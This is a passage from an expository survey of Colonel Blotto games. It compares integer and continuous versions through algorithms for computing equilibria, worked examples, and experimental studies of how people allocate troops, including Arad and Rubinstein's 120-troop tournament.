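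For a fixed accuracy, the running time grows roughly as K⁴ times the fourth power of the logarithm of the budget. Raising the budget from 100 units to 10,000 multiplies the running time by 16, but multiplies the size of the linear program by 10,000. Halving the error multiplies the bound on the running time by 64. In a second version of the algorithm, for games with few units per battlefield, halving the error only quadruples the bound.

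With more than two players, their method finds a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a shared random device may coordinate the players' allocations. *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) proves that even approximate equilibria of the ordinary kind are hard to compute in integer games with several players who value the battlefields differently.

### What a direct solution adds

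Games whose values the formulas don't determine can be solved directly. For example, the formulas only show that the value of (20,6;4) is between 0.70 and 0.75. The stronger player can play (7,7,5,1) with probability 2/3 and (7,7,3,3) with probability 1/3, in random order. If the weaker player sends y units to a battlefield, he wins y/12 of it on average, counting a tie as half. His six units therefore win him half a battlefield in total, and the stronger player's net payoff is (3.5 − 0.5)/4 = 3/4. This equals the upper bound from the formulas, so the game's value is 3/4.

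The weaker player can hold him to that by playing (6,0,0,0) or (4,2,0,0) with equal probability, also in random order. Sending x units to a battlefield then gives the stronger player at most (x + 1)/8, which adds up to 24/8 = 3 over the four battlefields. The value is therefore 3/4, compared with 13/16 in the continuous game.

Solving games directly is also a way to check the formulas. The value given above for games with B = m, 1 − (K − R)/K², is right when m is 1 or 2 but can be wrong when m is larger. For (9,3;3) it gives 2/3, but the true value is 3/4. The stronger player plays (4,4,1) with probability 3/4 and (3,3,3) with probability 1/4. The weaker player plays (3,0,0) with probability 3/4 and (2,1,0) with probability 1/4. Against a weaker player who puts everything on one random battlefield, (4,4,1) does better than an even split, because it is certain to win two battlefields and its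 last unit wins the third if that one is empty. Dziubiński's proof wrongly takes the even split to be the best reply.

The same formula gave the upper bound of 0.75 for 20 units against 6 or 7. The bound still holds, because the exact value against 6 units is 3/4 and a seventh unit cannot hurt the weaker player.

### What a table of numbers hides

After solving many games, Behnezhad and colleagues observed that the integer payoffs were very close to those of the continuous game, especially with many units per battlefield. One of their comparisons had two battlefields and a weaker player with 30 units. If ties are split equally, the formulas for two battlefields show that the integer and continuous values agree unusually often at this budget. When the stronger player's lead d is at least 2, the values differ exactly when d divides B + 1, where B is the weaker player's budget. Since 31 is prime,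 a lead of 31 is the only one that makes the values differ when B is 30, whereas seven leads do so when B is 29.

| Stronger player's lead | 5 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against 29, whole units | 0.155 | 0.183 | 0.292 | 0.417 |
| Against 29, divisible | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Against 30, either version | 0.143 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.333 |

Dziubiński points out that one would have to solve games for a wide range of budgets to notice the effects of remainders and odd budgets numerically, whereas his formulas show them directly.

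He adds that it is harder still to learn what optimal strategies look like. Numerical methods often return approximate equilibria, which need not resemble exact ones. In Borel's (7,7;3), the smoothed strategy described earlier lets an opponent gain only 1/135. A program that stops when neither player can gain more than 0.01 could return it, and the output would not show that each odd amount up to 5 should be half as likely as each even amount up to 4. An exact program avoids this error but reports only one of what may be many optimal strategies.

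### Turning the continuous game into a finite one

A computer can also approximate the continuous game by a finite one, but an evenly spaced grid can fail however fine it is, as the example with 3q and 2q units on two battlefields showed. Bichler and Ghosh avoid this problem with one idea about the opponent's replies and another about the player's own amounts.

Suppose a player uses only finitely many amounts on each battlefield. The opponent has infinitely many replies, but each gives the same result as tying or just exceeding one of these amounts (or zero) on each battlefield. A combination of such choices fits his budget if the chosen amounts add up to no more than the budget, or to strictly less if he exceeds any of them, since any remainder, however small, can be split among the excesses.

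In (3,2;2), the stronger player tosses a coin between (2,1) and (1,2). With a divisible budget, the weaker player can tie or exceed 0, 1 or 2 on each battlefield. He can tie 1 on both, but he can't exceed 1 on both, since that would take more than two units. Only 15 combinations fit within his budget, and checking them shows that the coin toss still guarantees the stronger player 1/4.

If the player uses whole units and the opponent's budget is a whole number, an opponent who can divide his budget into steps of 1/K, where K is the number of battlefields, can do everything that a fully divisible budget allows. The amounts he exceeds add up to at least one unit less than his budget, and that spare unit is enough to exceed each of them by 1/K. With two battlefields, half-units are enough, and the reply that broke the grid equilibrium used half-units.

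The second idea is to space the player's own amounts evenly by probability. Bichler and Ghosh start from a nearly optimal strategy, which they know exists but have not found. They round the amount sent to each battlefield down to one of a few equally likely levels of that battlefield's marginal distribution. In (5,3;3), the stronger player sends a battlefield exactly 3 units with probability 1/9 and otherwise draws the amount uniformly from 0 to 3. With nine levels, the rounded amounts are 0, 3/8, 3/4 and so on up to 21/8, and then 3, each with probability 1/9. Rounding leaves the frequently used amount of 3 unchanged.

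Rounding down never exceeds the budget. It also never moves more than one level of probability past any point, so with levels of size δ the opponent can gain at most a fraction δ of the total value. Spacing by amount does not guarantee this limit, because a tiny change in an amount that the player uses a third of the time can turn many ties into losses.

The amounts still depend on a strategy that nobody has computed. Bichler and Ghosh therefore prove that fractions with bounded denominators can replace these amounts without changing which combinations fit within the opponent's budget. This gives a finite game that can be specified in advance, though it is far too large to list in full. They solve it by a form of repeated play. The program keeps adjusting the marginals towards better payoffs, while choosing complete allocations that match those marginals as closely as possible. The final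 strategy draws at random from the chosen allocations, so it always stays within the budget.

For any budgets and any battlefield values on which the players agree, the result is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a fraction ε of the total value, even with a divisible budget. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of arithmetic steps is

K + min(K, 1/ε)² / ε⁵.

For a fixed ε, the time grows almost in proportion to the number of battlefields, because the method merges the least valuable battlefields into about 1/ε representative ones. The time grows much faster as ε shrinks, and with many battlefields, halving ε multiplies the second term by 128.

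The method handles cases that the coupling-based samplers cannot. In the earlier example with battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and b = 0.7, the General Lotto marginals gave only a lower bound of 0.3, whereas Bichler and Ghosh's algorithm can approximate the value to any desired accuracy.

### When each battlefield is a game of its own

In all these games, the larger allocation wins the battlefield. In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025), the players first allocate their units and then play a small zero-sum game on each battlefield, whose payoffs depend on how many units each player sent there. For example, a political party might divide its money between states and then choose a campaign in each one.

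The network method still works when players allocate whole units and payoffs add up over the battlefields. The flow describes the allocation, and extra variables describe what the player does on each battlefield. An equilibrium always exists, but players generally have to randomise their allocations.

Afiouni and colleagues compared a linear program with a learning method on games in which each player's chance of winning a battlefield is proportional to the units they send there, and either player may double the stakes. With 35 battlefields and 125 units against 70, the linear program took 80 minutes and the learning method took two minutes. With 50 battlefields and 200 units against 100, the linear program had not finished after seven hours, while the learning method took less than three hours.

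When budgets are divisible, there is sometimes an equilibrium in which the allocation is fixed and the players randomise only within the battlefields. This can happen when only one player, such as a defender, has units to allocate. Suppose a defender has one unit for two battlefields, the payoff at each is the amount sent there, and the total payoff is the expected payoff at the worse one. If the unit is divisible, he can always send half to each battlefield and get 1/2. If he has to send it whole, any fixed choice gives 0, and he needs a coin toss to get 1/2. Afiouni and colleagues prove that in games of this type, where the worst battlefield decides the payoff, an equilibrium with a fixed allocation exists whenever payoffs vary continuously with the allocation.

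When payoffs add up over the battlefields, continuity does not guarantee an equilibrium with a fixed allocation. Suppose the defender has one unit and sends x of it to one battlefield and the rest to another that is worth nothing. The attacker chooses between two attacks, against which the defender earns x² and (1 − x)². A fixed x guarantees the defender at most 1/4, at x = 1/2. But however the attacker mixes the two attacks, the defender can earn at least 1/2 with either x = 0 or x = 1, so no equilibrium with a fixed allocation exists.

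If the unit is indivisible, x can only be 0 or 1, and the defender can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose between them. A defender with a divisible unit can do the same, but Afiouni and colleagues leave randomised allocations of divisible budgets to future work.

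## People playing with whole units

Economists have studied how people choose allocations by running Blotto games in laboratories, in classrooms and online. Participants divide a limited number of tokens or troops, so they always play an integer game, but the experimenters usually compare their choices with the continuous solution.

### 200 tokens against 120

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, had 128 Purdue University students play with eight boxes as battlefields. The stronger side had 200 tokens and the weaker side 120, which they allocated in steps of half a token, and the stronger side won ties. Each student kept the same role for 15 rounds and earned money for every box won. Students met a randomly chosen opponent in each round in half of the sessions and kept the same opponent throughout in the other half.

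Roberson's solution predicts that the weaker side leaves each box empty with probability 0.4 and otherwise sends an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 50 tokens. The stronger side always draws from that uniform distribution and wins 70% of the boxes, for a net payoff of 0.4. The table compares this prediction with the results. The predicted rates of repetition assume that players draw a new allocation independently in each round.

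| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes won by the stronger side | 70% | 71% |
| Amounts above 50 tokens | none | 0.5% |
| Standard deviation of the amount in a box, stronger side | 14.4 | about 11 |
| Standard deviation of the amount in a box, weaker side | 16.6 | about 15 |
| Same amount in a box as in the previous round, stronger side | 1% | 52% with strangers, 18% with partners |
| Same amount in a box as in the previous round, weaker side | 16% | 36% with strangers, 24% with partners |

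The average payoffs match the prediction but are a weak test of it. If the weaker side follows the solution, a stronger player who always sends 25 tokens to every box also wins 70% of the boxes, because 25 tokens beat the empty boxes and half of the others. A weaker player who always sends 15 tokens to every box wins 30% against a stronger side that follows the solution. Both payoffs can therefore be close to the predicted values when only one side plays well.

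In the sessions with strangers, individual students' payoffs show that their opponents' amounts did not follow the predicted marginals exactly. If they had, every allocation with at most 50 tokens in each box would have earned the same on average. Instead, students on both sides earned more when they divided their tokens more unevenly, up to a point.

The weaker side left some boxes empty, as predicted. Chowdhury and colleagues show how often this happened only in a graph, so it is hard to compare with the predicted 40%. They note that players on both sides chose very low or moderately high amounts more often than predicted. Although all the boxes were worth the same, both sides sent more tokens to the first box than to the last. The stronger side sent an average of 26.2 tokens to the first and 22.3 to the last, and the weaker side sent 16.2 and 12.0.

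### Repeating an allocation

Students often sent a box exactly what they had sent it in the previous round, which is the clearest departure from the prediction. Some repetition is expected from the weaker side, since a player who leaves a box empty 40% of the time will leave it empty twice in a row 16% of the time. The stronger side should almost never repeat an amount, but against strangers it did so about half the time.

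Repeating the same amounts is a mistake only if the opponent can notice, and a student who meets a different opponent each round won't be caught. Chowdhury and colleagues found no evidence that changing the amount in a box raised payoffs in the sessions with strangers. With partners, changing it did raise payoffs, and students repeated themselves much less. Students playing strangers also tended to send more tokens to a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect, but this tendency disappeared with partners.

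The same students also played 15 rounds in which each player's chance of winning a box was proportional to the tokens he sent there. In equilibrium, each side then splits its tokens evenly, with 25 per box for the stronger side and 15 for the weaker. The students' choices clustered around these numbers, but in the last five rounds only 43% of the stronger side's choices and 37% of the weaker side's matched them exactly. The stronger side won 64% of the boxes, compared with 71% when the larger amount always won. The students therefore responded to the rules, despite having little experience of either game.

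An earlier version of the paper, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2009), described the results as supporting "all major theoretical predictions". The later version claims support only for the main qualitative predictions and reports interesting deviations.

### Why this experiment cannot separate the two versions

Steps of half a token make this the integer game (400,240;8). If ties were split equally, its value would be 0.4, the same as in the continuous game, because 8 divides 400 and both numbers are even. At that value the stronger side wins 70% of the boxes on average. With ties going to the stronger side, the value is slightly higher. The stronger side can then win at least 71/101 of the boxes on average, or 70.3%, by making every multiple of half a token from 0 to 50 equally likely in each box. An experiment of this size could not detect the difference between 70% and 70.3%.

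The exact strategies differ. With equally split ties, the stronger side's General Lotto solution uses only odd numbers of half-tokens, such as 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 tokens. In the experiment, only a minority of players used half-tokens. Players used them more often when the larger amount always won, and the weaker side used them more than the stronger side.

The two versions would differ more in a much smaller game. In (4,2;3), the stronger player wins 72% of the battlefields in the integer game and 78% in the continuous one. His optimal whole-unit strategy is simply to play (2,1,1) in random order. An experiment with such a game could test whether people find the whole-unit solution. Chowdhury and colleagues chose small steps to approximate the continuous game.

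### Equal budgets and nearly equal piles

Avrahami and Kareev, in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance* (2009), studied competitors who are judged on only a small sample of their performance. In their experiment with 144 participants, the computer picked one battlefield from each player at random and compared the two amounts, as in Hart's Colonel Lotto game. Their analysis showed that a weaker player should give up some battlefields to match the stronger player on the rest. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, weaker players in the experiment did this, and payoffs were again consistent with the theory.

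Participants did less well in a game with equal budgets, summarised in Arad and Rubinstein's *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*. Each player had 24 troops for eight battlefields, an average of 3 per battlefield. Nearly all the amounts were between 2 and 4, and many participants sent 3 troops everywhere. An opponent can beat that by sending 4 troops to six battlefields and none to the other two, which wins three-quarters of the battlefields for a net payoff of 1/2. The same allocation earns 1/4 even against a player who sends 2, 3 and 4 equally often.

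Arad and Rubinstein's theoretical prediction for this game is an even spread between 0 and 6. That is the only solution when troops are divisible, but with whole troops a player can also send 1, 3 and 5 equally often, since 24 and 8 are both even. An experimenter who expected the even spread would wrongly count this optimal play as a deviation. The mistake would not have mattered here, because amounts that stay between 2 and 4 fit neither solution.

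### 120 troops on six battlefields

Arad and Rubinstein collected 6,533 allocations for their experiment through a website. Students in 129 game theory classes in 25 countries submitted 4,605 of them, and readers of *Calcalist*, an Israeli business newspaper, submitted the other 1,928. Each participant divided 120 troops among six battlefields once, and the computer matched this allocation against everyone else's in the tournament. The score was the average number of battlefields won, with ties counting as losses for both players. The only prize was being named among the top three.

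Participants therefore wanted the highest score among many players, which is not quite the same as wanting a high expected score. Arad and Rubinstein chose a tournament to encourage daring choices. They report that the tournament's equilibrium is close to the two-player game's when there are very many players.

The table shows the most popular ways of dividing the troops, in any order.

| Division | Students | Their score | Readers | Their score |
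|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 11.4% | 2.33 | 11.1% | 2.09 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 0, 0 | 11.2% | 2.92 | 13.3% | 2.90 |
| 120, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4.7% | 0.99 | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| 40, 40, 40, 0, 0, 0 | 4.1% | 2.78 | 4.5% | 2.81 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20, 10, 10 | 2.9% | 2.74 | 2.0% | 2.66 |
| 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 0 | 2.8% | 3.12 | 4.0% | 2.94 |
| 30, 30, 29, 29, 1, 1 | 2.2% | 3.27 | 2.5% | 3.18 |
| 21, 21, 21, 21, 21, 15 | 2.0% | 3.20 | 4.8% | 2.81 |

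The same allocation, (2,31,31,31,23,2), won both tournaments, although two different people had submitted it. It scored 3.83 among the students and 3.77 among the readers. It wins four battlefields against (20,20,20,20,20,20), four against (0,0,30,30,30,30) and five against (30,30,30,30,0,0). The 30 best allocations in the two tournaments all had exactly two battlefields with 1, 2 or 3 troops.

The winner also benefited from the order of the battlefields, which does not matter in theory. Participants sent the most troops to the two middle battlefields and the fewest to the first and last. Among the students, 22% left the last battlefield empty, and 11% left each of the middle ones empty. The winning allocation had its two small piles at the ends, where opponents were most likely to have sent no troops.

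### Reasoning one step at a time

Arad and Rubinstein argue that, because there are so many possible allocations, people think about one feature of a strategy at a time instead of comparing whole strategies. For each feature, they start from an obvious choice and may then adjust it to beat what they expect others to choose.

One feature of an allocation is the number of battlefields that get more than 20 troops. The obvious starting point is none, as in the even split. If most people split evenly, the best reply is to give 24 troops to each of five battlefields and abandon the sixth, which wins five. If most people do that, a player can respond by giving 30 troops to each of four battlefields. Moving on to three battlefields is less clearly an improvement, because it does worse against people who took fewer steps. Four battlefields got more than 20 troops in the allocations of 26% of the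 students and 33% of the readers. Students who chose such an allocation took a median of 192 seconds to decide, compared with 113 seconds for those who split their troops evenly.

The last digit of each amount also matters. Most people start with round numbers, so 31 is a good reply to 30, and 32 to 31. Of the amounts the students chose, 62% ended in 0, 10% in 1 and 3% in 2, compared with 56%, 13% and 5% for the readers. Students who used only multiples of ten took 137 seconds, while those who used a 1 or 2 as a last digit took 214. Participants who used these digits more than twice won nearly 0.4 more battlefields on average, after allowing for the number of battlefields they had strengthened and the order in which they placed their troops.

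This part of the reasoning depends on whole units. If troops were divisible, a player could beat 30 by sending 30.01 and beat an empty battlefield by sending 0.01. Sending 30.01 to three battlefields and 0.01 to two would leave him 29.95 troops for the last one. The winner, playing in whole units, sent 31 to three battlefields and 2 to two, and had only 23 left. Divisible troops would also leave no natural size for the margin, since a player who expects 30.01 could send 30.02 or 30.011.

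To test this account, Arad and Rubinstein had the readers play a simpler game. Each of two players asks for between 91 and 100 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 100 if he asked for exactly one shekel less than the other. The numbers 99, 98 and 97 correspond to one, two and three steps of reasoning from the obvious choice of 100. Among the readers who had strengthened four or five battlefields and used last digits of 1 or 2, 59% chose one of these numbers, compared with 39% of those who had strengthened fewer than three and used neither digit. This supports the account, though Arad and Rubinstein acknowledge that the account leaves many details open, such as which features people consider and where they start.

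### The equilibrium of the same game

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski later worked out an equilibrium of this game. They let each player receive a fixed fraction of a tied battlefield, anywhere from nothing (the rule in the experiment) to the whole battlefield. The uniform strategy is an equilibrium for every such fraction, as in the example with two battlefields. In the experiment's game, this strategy makes every whole number from 0 to 40 equally likely on each battlefield, which a player can do by pairing off the battlefields.

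A player gains nothing by sending 41 troops to a battlefield to avoid a tie at 40. Under the experiment's rule, the extra troop raises his chance of winning there by 1/41, but it has to come from another battlefield, where his chance falls by 1/41. In equilibrium, each player wins each battlefield with probability 20/41, for an average of 120/41 ≈ 2.93 battlefields in total. This is slightly less than half because 1/41 of the battlefields end in ties.

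These marginals are as close to the continuous solution, which spreads each amount evenly from 0 to 40, as whole numbers allow. Under the standard rule, Hart's odd and even distributions are also optimal, as are their mixtures. Under the experiment's rule, it is no longer an equilibrium for both players to use the even distribution. Each would win only 20/7 ≈ 2.86 battlefields on average, while a player who switched to the odd distribution would never tie and would win 3. It is still an equilibrium for one player to use the odd distribution and the other the even one, and each then wins 3.

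If a tie is worth slightly more than half a battlefield to each player, players want ties instead of avoiding them, so the pairing of odd with even is no longer an equilibrium. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski show that, when K is even and divides the budget, only the strategies with uniform marginals remain equilibrium strategies for all tie rules close to the standard one. A small change in the value of a tie therefore removes the whole-number solutions that have no counterpart in the continuous game and keeps the one that resembles it.

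### What the equilibrium rules out

Equilibrium theory predicts little about which allocations people should choose. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove that every allocation with at most 40 troops on each battlefield occurs with positive probability in some equilibrium. These allocations include the even split, the winning allocation and all but one of the popular divisions in the table. The exception is (120,0,0,0,0,0), since they also prove that no equilibrium uses an allocation with all the troops on one or two battlefields.

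Equilibrium does restrict how often people choose each amount. If all the whole numbers from 0 to 40 were equally likely, multiples of ten would make up 5/41, or 12%, of the amounts, but in the experiment they made up about 60%. The overall spread was much closer to the prediction. When an amount is spread evenly between 0 and 40, a third of the draws are below about 13 and a third are above about 27. Among the students, the corresponding figures were 15 and 25 on the second battlefield and 8 and 21 on the last. The continuous solution describes roughly how the amounts were spread on some battlefields, but not the clustering at round numbers or the differences between the end and middle battlefields.

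Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski also simulated players who learn from experience. In each of 50 million rounds, each player chose the best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. To make this feasible, they ignored the order of the battlefields, which left 436,140 possible divisions. The resulting strategy used 11,008 of them, most often the even split, which was also the participants' favourite. Eight of the nine most popular allocations in the experiment were among the simulation's top 30 divisions, but the winning allocation ranked 272nd.

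The resemblance is limited, however, because the comparison covers rankings, not frequencies. Four piles of 30 came second in the experiment and 19th in the simulation. The even split also did badly in the experiment, whereas in an equilibrium every allocation that players use must earn the same payoff.

### How the uniform strategy would have scored

Another way to judge the uniform strategy is to calculate how it would have done against the actual participants. If an opponent sends s troops to a battlefield, with s at most 40, the uniform strategy wins it with probability (40 − s)/41. Against an opponent who sends at most 40 troops to each of the six battlefields, it therefore wins an average of (240 − 120)/41 = 120/41, or about 2.93, battlefields. It wins more on average against anyone who sends more than 40 troops to one battlefield, for example 4.88 against a player who sends all 120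 to one.

If we count only these extreme players, the uniform strategy would have won an average of at least 3.02 battlefields among the students and 2.97 among the readers, while participants in both groups averaged about 2.7. The uniform strategy would have beaten five of the students' eight popular divisions and seven of the readers', without using information about what people usually do.

The difference between whole and divisible troops is small at this scale. A player who could divide his troops and spread each amount evenly between 0 and 40 would almost never tie, and would win at least 3 battlefields on average against any whole-unit opponent. That is only 0.07 more than the whole-number version guarantees. About 70% of the students' amounts were even, so a player who used only the odd numbers from 1 to 39 would have tied less often, but he would have won only about 0.03 more battlefields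 on average than with the uniform strategy.

Among the students, the winning allocation scored about 0.8 battlefields more than the uniform strategy guarantees. It did well because the other participants preferred round numbers and neglected the first and last battlefields. An opponent who knew the allocation in advance could win five of the six battlefields, for example with (3,32,32,0,24,29).
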